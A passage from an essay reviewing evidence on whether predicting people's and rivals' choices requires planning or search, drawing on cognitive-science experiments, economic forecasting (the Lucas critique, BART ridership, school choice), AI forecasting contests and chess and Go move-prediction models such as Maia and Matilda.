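In the last column, the probability of each route is proportional to e^(−0.5 × length). Once the walker goes round, the probability that the goal is A is 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.27), or about 0.70. If a walker heading for A would next turn towards A with probability 0.9, and one heading for B would do so with probability 0.2, the predicted probability of a turn towards A is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

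If the wall had no gap, everybody would have to go round it, and we could learn nothing about the goal from the walker's route. The inference therefore depends on a route the walker didn't take. The model also has to compute a separate plan for each possible goal, which is why Baker and colleagues describe inverse planning as significantly harder than ordinary planning.

They tested the model on people who watched animated "aliens" move through simple mazes. In the first experiment, 16 people rated which goal an alien was heading for. In the second, another 16 saw a longer path and rated which goal the alien had in mind earlier. In the third, 23 people saw one or more complete paths and predicted which of two routes the alien would take from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between people's average ratings and the predictions of four versions of the model, where 1 would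 be a perfect match.

| What people judged | One fixed goal | Goal can change | Possible stop on the way | Latest move only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current goal | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Earlier goal | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Future route | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The last column shows a simple heuristic, under which the alien's goal is whatever it has just moved towards. It did nearly as well as the best planning model in the first two experiments, because most paths pointed clearly to one goal. It failed on a few paths that Baker and colleagues designed to distinguish the models. In some of these, the alien's latest moves fitted goals A and B equally well, but it had earlier gone round a wall instead of through a gap. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the heuristic gave them about equal probability.

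The third experiment is the most relevant to forecasting. In one condition, the alien crossed the same square on every path, but only because a wall was in the way, and people expected it to take the direct route from a new starting point. In another, the alien went out of its way to cross that square when there was no wall, and people expected another detour. A predictor that only counted the alien's visits to the square would have forecast a detour in both conditions.

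This is good evidence that people take account of what an agent could have done instead. It is weaker evidence about how they do it, because a different process could also produce answers that correlate highly with the model's. The mazes were also small enough for people to see the shortest route almost at once.

People start expecting others to act efficiently early in life. Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which infants under a year old expected an agent to keep taking the most efficient path to its goal after the surroundings changed. By age five, according to Liu and Spelke (2017), children assume that people have planned their actions to get the most benefit.

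The aliens in these experiments moved alone, so they were not strategic agents. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to agents that help or obstruct one another, for example when one is trying to climb a hill. To recognise an action as help, the observer has to consider both the climber's goal and the helper's.

### The guessing game

*Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) reports experiments in which players had to predict each other. Groups of 15 to 18 people each chose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever was closest to a fixed multiple of the group's average won 20 German marks. In four of the ten groups, the multiple was two thirds. With that multiple, the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0, because whenever a group chooses higher numbers, someone in it has a reason to go lower.

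A player who expects the others to choose at random expects an average of 50, and should guess 33. A player who expects everybody else to reason that way should guess two thirds of 33, or 22. After *n* steps of reasoning, the guess is 50 × (2/3)ⁿ. Nagel counted guesses within a range around each of these numbers.

| Steps of reasoning | Predicted guess | Range counted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 45–50 |
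| 1 | 33.3 | 30–37 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 20–25 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 13–16 |

In the first round, almost half of the guesses were in the ranges for one or two steps, and few fell between those ranges. At most 10 percent of players reasoned three or more steps. Nobody chose 0, the equilibrium, and 10 percent chose numbers above 67, higher than two thirds of the average could be. The average guess was 36.7, so the target was about 24.5. A player who reasoned all the way to the equilibrium would have been much further from the target than one who stopped after two steps.

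The average guess also changed with the rules. It was 27.1 when the multiple was one half and 60.1 when it was four thirds. These players had no record of earlier rounds, so many of them must have reasoned from the rules.

However, not all of that reasoning involved planning on other players' behalf. Someone who guesses 33 has found a best response but assumes that everyone else guesses at random. Only a guess of about 22 or lower suggests that the player also worked out the others' best responses. Even then, each step is a single multiplication, which is far easier than finding a rival's best move in chess.

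The groups played four rounds and saw all the guesses after each one. The guesses fell towards 0, but this doesn't seem to be because players reasoned more deeply each time. When Nagel measured the steps from the previous round's average instead of from 50, the most common depth stayed at two. She found that a simple kind of learning explained the guesses better. Players whose last guess had been too high or too low adjusted in the direction that would have helped, which doesn't require computing a best response. The same people may therefore plan when a game is new and rely more on experience once they have some.

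### Evidence from the brain

Mirror neurons fire both when an animal performs a goal-directed action and when it watches another perform one. In 1998 Goldman and the neuroscientist Vittorio Gallese linked them to simulation theory, since they might let an observer simulate another's action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the objection that the observer may first work out the other's intention by some other method, and use mirroring only to predict the next movement. Mirroring a movement is also much simpler than choosing between options, so mirror neurons are weak evidence that people predict others by planning as if in their place.

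Brain activity during a task doesn't show that the task depends on that activity, so the effects of brain damage are often better evidence. Some people with Huntington's disease, which damages areas involved in disgust, have trouble both feeling disgust and recognising it in faces, even though they still know what disgust is. But they can recognise it from other visual cues, so they have another method when simulation fails. These findings also may not extend to predicting a competitor's pricing decision, which is a very different task.

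In a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick, which Dennett discusses, enormously intelligent Martians predict the closing price on Wall Street by following every particle. Unlike human predictors, they never treat a broker as somebody who wants something. Dennett didn't deny that their forecasts would be correct, but he replied that they would miss a real pattern. A broker could order the same 500 shares with many different movements of the fingers and voice, and the market would respond in the same way.

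People can't predict others by tracking every particle, and they often have to predict someone they have just met in a situation new to both. Planning from the other person's position works well enough under those conditions, and it takes little extra effort for a brain that already makes its own plans. A predictor trained on millions of recorded decisions works under very different conditions, so the human method may not be the best one for it.

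## Evidence from markets, laboratory games and forecasting contests

Economists have compared solving predictors with counting predictors since the 1970s, mainly to predict how people will respond to a new policy. They call their solving predictors *structural models*. The modeller starts from a theory of how people decide, uses past choices to estimate what they want, and works out what they would choose under the new policy. With a counting predictor, the modeller instead fits a pattern to past behaviour and assumes it will continue.

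### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that patterns fitted to past data are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy. These patterns come from people's decisions, which depend partly on the policy they expect, so a change of policy can change the patterns.

Many forecasting models of the time implied that a government could keep unemployment low by accepting higher inflation. In Lucas's account, a seller who sees the price of its product rise can't tell whether demand for that product has grown or all prices are going up. Sellers therefore produce more when inflation is higher than they expected.

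Suppose inflation has averaged 2 percent for years, and output has been 1 percent above trend for every point of inflation above 2. A forecaster who extends this pattern would predict that permanent inflation of 5 percent will keep output 3 percent above trend. But sellers had produced more because unexpected inflation misled them, so once they expect 5 percent, output returns to trend. A forecaster who knew why sellers had produced more could predict this without any record of 5 percent inflation.

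Lucas used an investment tax credit to estimate how large such errors can be. The standard forecasts assumed that firms would treat any credit as permanent. The table shows a firm's cost of using a $100 machine for a year with a 10 percent credit. As in Lucas's estimate, capital costs 14 percent a year and the machine loses 15 percent of its value. At the end of the year, the machine is worth what the same amount of new equipment would then cost after any credit.

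| Situation | Purchase plus cost of capital | Expected value after a year | Cost of a year's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit now or later | 114.0 | 85.0 | 29.0 |
| Permanent credit | 102.6 | 76.5 | 26.1 |
| Credit now, none next year | 102.6 | 85.0 | 17.6 |
| No credit now, one-in-five chance next year | 114.0 | 83.3 | 30.7 |

A permanent credit lowers the cost by 2.9. If credits instead last one year and return after five years on average, the arrival of a credit lowers the cost by 13.1, from 30.7 to 17.6. This drop is about 4.5 times as large, and in Lucas's model the amount of equipment firms want rises in proportion. Lucas thought the true ratio was probably somewhat smaller, because his calculation assumed that firms adjust fully within a year, but he thought the standard forecasts could still be several times too low.

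Lucas's argument supports the dependence claim, and also the oracle argument's claim that records of past behaviour are not enough in new situations. It gives less support to the search claim. Lucas proposed using past data to estimate how behaviour changes when policy rules change, and a counting predictor could do the same if its records covered enough different policies.

Lucas also accepted that his critique rarely matters for short-term forecasts, which he thought were good and getting better. The critique also limits solving predictors. If a government changes policy without announcing a rule, a forecaster doesn't know what people expect, and Lucas doubted that any conceivable model could predict their response.

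### Forecasts checked against events

In the early 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden set out to forecast how many commuters would use Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), a railway then under construction around San Francisco. Planners usually relied on gravity models, which estimate travel between two zones from their sizes and the travel time between them, but these were little help in predicting the use of a kind of transport that didn't exist yet.

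McFadden's team instead surveyed individual commuters and estimated how much they minded cost, walking, waiting and time on board. Their model uses these estimates to score each way of travelling, and a commuter picks each option with probability proportional to e^score. The team could then add BART as a new option with its own fares and times. The model predicts a commuter's choice through a small search, in which it scores and compares the options available to that commuter.

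McFadden reported in Access Magazine (2002) that the official forecast for BART's share of trips to work was about 15 percent, and his team's was 6.3 percent. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2 percent.

In *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test*, Kenneth Train (1977) got a much worse result from a similar model estimated from the choices of 771 workers before BART opened. The table gives the percentage of workers using each kind of transport.

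| | McFadden, predicted | McFadden, actual | Train, predicted | Train, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, alone | 55.8 | 59.9 | 53.2 | 59.5 |
| Carpool | 22.9 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 21.6 |
| Bus | 14.9 | 12.2 | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| BART | 6.3 | 6.2 | 12.3 | 6.8 |

Most of Train's error on BART came from overestimating how many workers would walk to it. His model predicted 7.5 percent, but only 0.6 percent did, or four people in his sample. Train concluded that people disliked something about walking to BART that didn't apply to walking to a bus, so data from before BART couldn't have revealed it. He also suspected that his figures for walking times to bus stops were too short.

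In Access Magazine, McFadden admitted to a similar mistake. His team had overestimated how far people would walk and how many would take the bus, and he wrote that the forecast was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". The BART case isn't a fair test of counting either, since the official forecast was based only loosely on a gravity model and, in McFadden's view, partly on boosterism.

Other researchers test a model on data they did not use to estimate it. In 2006, Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin did this with a model of how Mexican parents decide on schooling for their children. They estimated it without data from after a school subsidy began, and the effects it predicted were broadly similar to those in a randomised trial of the subsidy. Pathak and Shi (2018), in *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?*, point out that such tests are weaker when researchers can try several models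 and report only the one that fits.

Pathak and Shi avoided this problem by publishing their forecasts before Boston changed its school admissions in 2014. Families there rank the schools they want, and the reform changed which schools they could rank. In one of the two main entry grades, a typical applicant lost sixteen options, kept nine and gained three. Pathak and Shi compared structural models with a rule that requires no estimation. Under the rule, families prefer schools in a higher tier of test results and, within a tier, schools closer to home.

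The rule did as well as the models in one of the two grades. Most of the models' errors came from wrong forecasts of who would apply. When Pathak and Shi used data on the actual applicants instead, the models consistently beat the rule, and refitting them to choices made after the reform didn't significantly improve their predictions. This suggests that families' preferences had stayed much the same, as structural models assume. For this forecast, knowing who would apply mattered more than modeling the details of how families chose.

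Boston was an easy case in one respect, because the models didn't need to predict what families expected of one another. The city's assignment method gives families no reason to misstate their preferences when they rank schools, whatever other families do.

Airlines respond to one another. To simulate a merger, economists typically estimate the demand for flights, assume that each airline's fares are a best response to the others', and solve for the fares that would result if two of the airlines set theirs together. Pathak and Shi cite a 2006 study by Peters that found these simulations did not accurately predict ticket prices after airline mergers. A simulation can fail because a merger changes the airlines' costs, or because airlines don't set fares the way the model assumes.

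The airline mergers are the test closest to the price-cut example, and the solving predictor did poorly on them, though that doesn't show that a counting predictor would have done better. In the earlier study of Procter & Gamble's switch to value pricing, computed responses beat statistical estimates of how firms react, so solving has a mixed record at predicting rival firms.

### New people and new lotteries

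In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) ran a more controlled comparison between two economic models and two machine-learning methods that include no theory of choice. The economic models were expected utility and cumulative prospect theory, which allows for people misjudging probabilities and treating losses differently from gains. The data came from 14 papers in which 44 groups of people stated the sure amount they considered as good as a given lottery.

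When the training and test data came from the same group, both learning methods beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups, but not by much. On average, prospect theory's error was 6 percent larger than that of a random forest, one of the learning methods.

Andrews and colleagues then trained each method on one group and tested it on another. They divided each method's error on the second group by the lowest error any method achieved when trained on that group itself. The middle 90 percent of these ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest.

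The learning methods worked for new people but fell behind when the lotteries were different. Thirty of the groups came from a single study in which nearly all of them valued the same 27 lotteries, and among these groups the methods transferred about equally well. Andrews and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with new lotteries using a method trained on only one, an even chance of 10 or nothing, which people valued at 3. The method must then value a lottery that pays 20 with probability 0.1 and 10 otherwise. A simple decision tree predicts 3 again, although this lottery never pays less than 10. Expected utility predicts just under 11.

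The counting predictor in the price-cut example fails in the same way when the rival's payoffs change. A formula, rather than search, helped the economic models here. It turns prizes and probabilities into a value without comparing any actions, and it carries over to new lotteries much as Bouton's rule carries over to new positions in Nim. The gap also narrowed when Andrews and colleagues trained the methods on three groups instead of one, so more varied data may make up for some of the missing theory.

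### Human choices in 2,416 games

In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) studied how people play games that, unlike lotteries, involve an opponent. Their 4,673 participants each played 20 games out of a set of 2,416, with a new anonymous opponent every time and no feedback between games. Each player had two options, so eight payoffs described the whole game. Zhu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from those payoffs what share of people would choose each option.

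They compared the network with theories of strategic behaviour on a scale where random guessing gets 0 and the network gets 100.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 24 |
| One step of reasoning, with noise and risk aversion, same settings in every game | 82 |
| Two steps of reasoning, with the amount of noise varying by game | 96 |
| Number of steps also varying by game | 97 |
| Neural network alone | 100 |

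The middle three methods build on the steps of reasoning in Nagel's guessing game. A player estimates what the opponent will do, works out the expected utility (EU) of options A and B, and chooses A with probability

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−η × (EU(A) − EU(B)))).

The number η measures how reliably the player picks the better option. At zero the player chooses at random. For example, suppose a player has these payoffs and no risk aversion:

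| | Opponent plays C | Opponent plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses A | 30 | 10 |
| Player chooses B | 20 | 25 |

A player who takes one step of reasoning expects C and D equally often, so A is worth 20 and B is worth 22.5. If η is 0.2, this player chooses A with probability 0.38. A player who takes two steps first looks at the opponent's payoffs. If C is clearly better for the opponent, the player might expect C with probability 0.8. Then A is worth 26 and B is worth 21, and this player chooses A with probability 0.73. In a more confusing game where η is only 0.05, the probability would be 0.56.

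Earlier models used the same η for every game. Zhu and colleagues got most of the improvement from 82 to 96 or 97 by having a neural network set the noise separately for each game. People respond less reliably in some games than in others, such as when the trade-offs between options are awkward or finding the equilibrium takes more steps. In a follow-up experiment with 500 new games, people took longer and were less sure of their choices in games that scored higher on Zhu and colleagues' complexity index. Both correlations were modest, at 0.23 and 0.24.

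The low score for Nash equilibrium shows that a solving predictor can do badly if it makes the wrong assumptions about how people plan. Nash equilibrium assumes that everyone plans perfectly and expects everyone else to do so too. A solving predictor that models people's limited and error-prone planning does far better.

The neural network's score doesn't show whether it plans. Nobody built best responses into it, yet a model that computes them explicitly does almost as well. The network could have learned to compute them too, since a game in which each player has two options requires only a few multiplications and additions. It could also have learned rules of thumb, such as that people avoid an option with a very low payoff, and combined enough of them to get similar answers.

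Zhu and colleagues also drew their training and test games from the same set, so the network wasn't tested on a change like the new lotteries. They left out games with no pure-strategy equilibrium, such as matching pennies, where players have the most reason to try to outguess each other.

### Predicting a partner without responding

A system can predict another player correctly and still fail to use the prediction. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) reports experiments with GPT-4, a language model now several generations old, in a coordination game called the Battle of the Sexes. In a typical version, two players each choose J or F. If both choose J, the first player earns 10 and the second earns 7. If both choose F, the first earns 7 and the second earns 10. If they choose differently, neither earns anything.

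GPT-4 did badly with a partner that simply alternated between the two options, because it kept choosing the option that would give it the higher payoff if both players chose it. That strategy earns an average of 5 per round, while matching the partner's alternation would earn 8.5. Yet when the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict the partner's next move, it picked up the pattern after a few rounds. When they had it predict before each choice, it started to alternate too.

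*Position* (2024), a paper on how researchers test language models' understanding of other minds, calls the ability to predict a partner *literal* theory of mind and the ability to adapt to one *functional* theory of mind. In one set-up, a model predicts its partner's next move, and a second prompt gives it that prediction and asks for the best reply. The tested models could predict well and still adapt poorly, even to partners that always made the same move.

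These results count against a strong form of the blurring claim, since the same model made poor choices despite its good forecasts. But the GPT-4 experiment suggests the gap can be easy to close, because one extra question in the prompt was enough. The results don't support the search claim, since predicting a partner that alternates takes no planning.

### Forecasting contests

Newer AI systems forecast real events about as well as the best people. Robert de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that in August 2026 an AI system was leading the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. A year earlier, he had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now works with a company that makes AI forecasters.

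*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). Their lead had been 1.25 points in the spring and about 20 a year before that. Individual professionals still took the top four places. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July, reports a similar result on another benchmark.

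Many of the questions in these contests concern strategic agents. In the spring, for example, forecasters had to predict how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by a certain date. The answers depend on what people at those companies and their competitors decide. But a forecaster can answer the first question fairly well by looking up earlier deliveries, and the second by reading the news, so a good score doesn't imply that a bot worked out anyone's best response.

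The question in the oracle debate, "what happens if I do A?", is also harder to test than these. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges for AI, such as how a Democratic election win would affect the chances of a stock market crash. Such forecasts are difficult to score because only one of the conditions comes true. A bot might be excellent at forecasting whether a shop will cut its price but poor at forecasting what would happen if it did.

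Contest rankings also don't show how much step-by-step reasoning contributes. Alexander describes the leading systems as usually being language models inside specialised forecasting programs. These systems differ in their underlying models and the information they find, as well as in how they reason. A better test would give one model the same information with and without written reasoning, and check whether the reasoning helps more on questions about rivals than on questions about rainfall. Even then, a model might use its written reasoning to look up past cases rather than to plan, or might plan without writing anything down.

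Bots can also rely on other people's reasoning. On some questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters the current price in a prediction market, which reflects whatever analysis the traders have done. Most forecasters on the benchmark are less accurate than the price they saw.

Accuracy alone doesn't reveal a predictor's method. A bot that gives a 90 percent chance that a rival will match a price cut gets the same score whether it compared the rival's payoffs, counted past price cuts or copied the odds from a prediction market.

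## Experiments on predicting players' moves with and without search

The most direct way to test whether search improves forecasts is to add search to a predictor and measure the difference. Researchers have mostly done this with board games, which have huge records of human play and rules that let a program look ahead without error.

### Imitation models

An *imitation model* is a network trained on records of agents' past actions to predict their next ones. The best-known one for chess is Maia, from *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020). Its design is based on AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, but Maia learned from games between people on the website Lichess. Separate versions cover player ratings from 1100, about beginner level, to 1900. Maia assigns a probability to each legal move without looking ahead.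 Researchers usually report *top-1 accuracy*, the share of positions in which the player chose the model's most probable move.

Chess engines such as Stockfish and Leela search deeply and play far better than any human, but they predict human moves poorly. Maia's lowest accuracy was 46 percent, when the 1900 version predicted the moves of players rated 1100. No version of Stockfish or Leela exceeded that accuracy for players at any level tested. Using an engine this way, as a solving predictor, means assuming that people play as well as it does.

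*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* also reports that adding a small amount of search to Maia tended to make its predictions worse.

### Search that stays close to human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, got the opposite result by keeping the search closer to Maia's own predictions. They used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores one line of play at a time. Each exploration, or playout, works like this:

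1. Pick the move with the highest score, then do the same for the opponent's reply, and so on.
2. On reaching a new position, stop and have the network estimate who will win.
3. Add that estimate to the running average for every move along the way.

The score in step 1 is

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a)).

Here Q(a) is the average result of move *a* so far, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. P(a) is the probability Maia assigns to the move, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries in that position. The second term favours moves that people often play, and it shrinks as the search tries them more. After 50 playouts, the program predicts the move it has tried most often.

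The number c controls how closely the search follows human play. In effect, the search looks for the probabilities π(a) that make this quantity as large as possible:

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ × Σ P(a) log(P(a) / π(a)), where λ = c / √N.

The first sum is the expected result, and the second is the distance between the new probabilities and Maia's.

Suppose Maia gives move A a probability of 60 percent and move B 40 percent, but the search finds that B has an expected result of 0.2 and A only 0. With 49 tries, the formula gives these predictions:

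| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 60% | 40% |
| c = 10 | 57% | 43% |
| c = 2 | 43% | 57% |
| c = 0.5 | 18% | 82% |

At c = 2 the program switches its prediction to B. At c = 0.5 it gives little weight to the fact that most people play A.

Jacob and colleagues tried five values of c, from 10 down to 0.5. The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent.

| Players | No search | Search, best c | Search, c = 0.5 |
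|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 50.1 |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2 | 54.3 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.5 | 57.1 |

The gains are small, and the gain for players rated 1100 is not much larger than the standard error of about 0.1. But the gains grow with players' skill and with the time they have to think. For players rated 1900, the gain was 0.8 points in three-minute games and 2.2 points in games with 15 minutes plus 15 seconds a move, though the second figure has a standard error of almost 0.6. We would expect this if stronger players and players with more time plan more, and the search captures some of that planning.

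With too much weight on search (c = 0.5), Maia's 1900 version scored 94 percent against the same version without search but predicted human moves less accurately.

Jacob and colleagues also tested search in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players give their orders at the same time and so must anticipate one another. Their program considered up to 30 likely actions for each player and searched for an approximate equilibrium one turn ahead, again with a penalty for departing from human play. At best, it predicted people's moves as accurately as the imitation model did, though it scored 1.4 times as much when it played. Without the penalty, its predictions were much worse. Diplomacy resembles a market with several rivals more than chess does, so the lack of gain in accuracy counts against the search claim. A search that looked more than one turn ahead might have done better.

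### Predicting moves and predicting results

*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, an imitation model trained on 91 million games. Allie predicts the next move, how long the player will think about it, and who will win. Its top-1 accuracy was 55.7 percent without search and 55.9 percent with it. The version with search ran more playouts in positions where it predicted a person would think longer. For players rated 2300 and above, the version with search did better than the one without.

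Search made much more difference when Allie played against people. Against opponents rated 2500, Allie performed like a player rated 2136 without search and 2528 with it. Zhang and colleagues note that without search it made blunders that strong players don't make. A single blunder can lose a game while hardly affecting Allie's average accuracy over all moves.

The same problem could affect anyone who forecasts a long interaction one move at a time, because one unlikely early mistake can spoil every later prediction. A forecaster who only needs the result can predict it directly. Allie's estimates of who would win, made without search, were about as accurate as Stockfish's after searching a million positions, but Allie had the advantage of being given the players' ratings.

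### Matilda

*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) is the most careful attempt so far to isolate what search contributes. Its system builds on Maia-3, which was released in May 2026 as a successor to Maia. Maia-3 selects its 16 most probable moves, Stockfish searches and scores each one, and a small network uses the scores to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. Sixteen moves are enough because 99.7 percent of the time they include the move the player chose, even for players rated above 3000 on Lichess, where a rating of 2500 is already in the top 1 percent.

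In fast games by players rated above 3000, Matilda's top-1 accuracy was 66.1 percent, against 60.1 percent for Maia-3. Part of this improvement came from Matilda's extra training on games by elite players rather than from search. Carlson therefore trained two more versions on the same data with the same random seed, and gave Stockfish's scores to only one of them. The *search marginal* is the difference between the two.

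A marginal is the percentage by which search reduces the average loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability given to the move the player chose, so a marginal of 5 percent does not mean 5 more correct predictions in every 100. For players rated above 2800, Maia-3's average loss equals the loss from giving the chosen move a probability of 32 percent every time. Reducing that loss by 2.3 percent is like raising the probability to 32.5 percent, and reducing it by 9.6 percent is like raising it to 35 percent.

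| Chess players' rating | Search marginal with Stockfish | Search marginal with Leela |
|---|---|---|
| 2800–2900 | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 2900–3000 | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Above 3000 | 9.6% | 6.6% |

The version without Stockfish's scores improved on Maia-3 by only about 0.5 percent, so the extra training alone made little difference. Carlson measured the marginal only for players rated above 2800, and the figures for those above 3000 come from just 3,881 moves.

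Carlson repeated the experiment in Go, with an imitation network and search from KataGo, a leading Go program.

| Go players | Search marginal | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs, 5–6 dan | −0.12% | −0.26 to 0.01 |
| Amateurs, 7 dan and above | 0.04% | −0.11 to 0.17 |
| Professionals, 2014–15 games | 1.82% | 1.17 to 2.45 |
| Professionals, 2025 games | 2.22% | 1.56 to 2.91 |

The 2014–15 games took place before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and professionals began to study with strong programs. Search helped predict those games about as much as the recent ones, so it doesn't seem to work only because players have memorised computer moves. Jacob and colleagues' results imply that search reduced the loss in predicting Go professionals' moves by about 2.1 percent, which is close to Carlson's figures despite the different method.

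The comparison between amateurs and professionals is less reliable because KataGo searched the amateurs' positions less thoroughly. For amateurs, it examined 100 continuations per position, shared among 24 candidate moves, and only about a third of the candidates got a score. For professionals, it examined 150 continuations for each of 16 candidates, or 2,400 per position. The weaker search may be why search added almost nothing to the predictions of amateurs' moves, and Carlson warns against treating that result as proof that search doesn't help.

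Carlson's figures also imply that the version without search did slightly worse than the original imitation network on the 2025 games. The version with search had a loss 2.22 percent lower than the version without search, but 1.87 percent lower than the original network.

### Where the search helped

Carlson divided the chess positions by whether the player chose Stockfish's top move. When the player did, search reduced the loss by 21 percent, or by 41 percent if Maia-3's top move was a clear mistake. When the player chose another move, search increased the loss by about 4 percent. Carlson interprets the 41 percent reduction as a sign that experts calculate and so avoid mistakes that look natural. But the scores shift probability towards Stockfish's top move, which is bound to help when the player chooses that move. A forecaster also doesn't know in advance which group a position belongs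 to.

It is more informative to group positions by something the forecaster can know before the player moves. In about 5 percent of positions, Stockfish rated Maia-3's top-ranked move at least a pawn worse than the best candidate. Carlson's figures imply that these positions provided about a third of the total improvement, so search helped roughly eight or nine times as much per position there as in the rest.

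The full Matilda system, which combines search with extra training, showed a similar pattern. It improved on Maia-3 by only 0.2 percent in the first few moves of a game, when players often follow memorised openings, and by 3 to 4 percent later. The improvement was 5.7 percent for moves in which a knight threatened a rook or queen, and 1.6 percent for quiet pawn moves. It is also partly predictable when search will help. Carlson fitted a simple rule that set the amount of search for each position in advance, and it achieved 82 percent of the benefit with half the computation.

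One result doesn't fit the idea that search works by modelling the players' own calculations. Matilda's improvement was larger when players had less than ten seconds left (4.1 percent) than when they had over a minute (2.6 percent), although players with so little time can hardly calculate. But players usually run short of time late in the game, when the improvement was larger, so the stage of the game may explain the difference.

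The search marginal also combines the effects of looking ahead and judging positions well, because Stockfish's scores depend on both and the version without search received neither. When Carlson substituted scores from a deeper search that took about 15 times as much computation, the results hardly changed for players rated between 2800 and 3000, but the improvement over Maia-3 rose by 1.9 percentage points for players above 3000. A third version, with Stockfish's judgement of each position but no look-ahead, would show how much of the marginal comes from looking ahead.

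Search may also be making up for a lack of data. Maia-3's training treated all players above 2600 as one group and included no more of their games than of games from a single 100-point range lower down. Carlson's control used more elite games but kept Maia-3 fixed, so it doesn't show how well a network trained mainly on such games would do. An intermediate version of Matilda did 5.4 percent worse than Maia-3 at predicting former world champion Magnus Carlsen's moves, even though it had Stockfish's scores. After further training on games by players above 3000, it did 6.2 percent better. This result covers only one player and 373 moves, but it suggests that the scores help little until a predictor has learned how such players' choices relate to them.

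### Improvements without search

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested Maia-3 on the same positions as Allie. Maia-3 predicted 57.1 percent of moves correctly without search, compared with 55.9 percent for Allie with search, and it is less than a quarter of Allie's size. A better design for learning patterns therefore helped far more than search, which added 0.2 points to Allie's accuracy. Maia-3's advantage also grew with the players' ratings.

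Carlson's checks of Maia-3 show something similar for network size. The table compares two versions of Maia-3, neither of which searches. The version that Matilda uses has 23 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and the other has 79 million.

| Players' rating | Smaller network | Larger network | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900–1200 | 51.9% | 52.1% | 0.2 |
| 1500–1800 | 54.6% | 55.1% | 0.5 |
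| 2100–2300 | 56.8% | 58.8% | 2.0 |
| 2500–2800 | 58.8% | 61.2% | 2.4 |
| Above 2800 | 56.8% | 58.0% | 1.2 |

These gains also rise with skill, except in the top group, so larger gains for stronger players are not by themselves evidence that prediction requires search. Strong players' moves may simply depend on more complicated patterns, which a larger network can learn. The larger network might also look ahead internally.

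*Predicting Human Chess Moves* (Zhong, Huang and Greenberg, 2025) tests much simpler models, which estimate the next move from how often it followed the last four half-moves (moves by one side) in past games. The models have no information about the board, and there is a separate one for each of seven skill levels. Their accuracy was lowest in the middle of the game, around the 50th half-move, and especially low for novices and experts. Zhong and colleagues suggest that novices play almost at random at that stage, while experts depart from common patterns. If so, search might help predict the experts' moves but could do little to predict the novices'. The paper's headline improvement of 39.1 percent, for naming the right move within three guesses, compares two ways of using these models, so it isn't evidence about search.

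Skidanov, Weiss and colleagues (2025), in *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess*, predicted moves using textbook principles, such as controlling the centre and castling early. Their models judged whether a player would choose a given move, which is much easier than choosing the right move from all the legal ones. In openings between players rated 1200 to 1600, they were right 80 to 84 percent of the time, and the paper gives 47 to 53 percent for Maia. Half the cases were "yes" and half "no", so guessing would have scored 50 percent. On a second task, estimating how likely each move was, their models did not match Maia.

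Information about the individual player can also improve predictions. Carlson gave Matilda a short numerical description of each player's style, learned from that player's earlier moves. This description reduced the loss by 1.4 percent for players rated 1000 to 1250 and by 0.3 percent for those rated 2250 to 2500. The benefit rose again above 2900, but Carlson thinks this partly reflects differences in strength. For weaker players, learning more about the person may be the best way to improve a forecast, as in the blood-pressure example, where more planning could not replace information about the agent.

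These experiments count against the general claim that prediction requires search. A predictor without search correctly predicts a player's move more than half the time, and for most players search adds at most one percentage point of accuracy. The experiments support the narrower claim that came out of Tallinn's objection, that search matters when a forecast depends on the details of a skilled choice in a new situation. That support is limited because nobody knows how much of the gain a larger network trained on more elite games could achieve without search.

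### Agents stronger than any human

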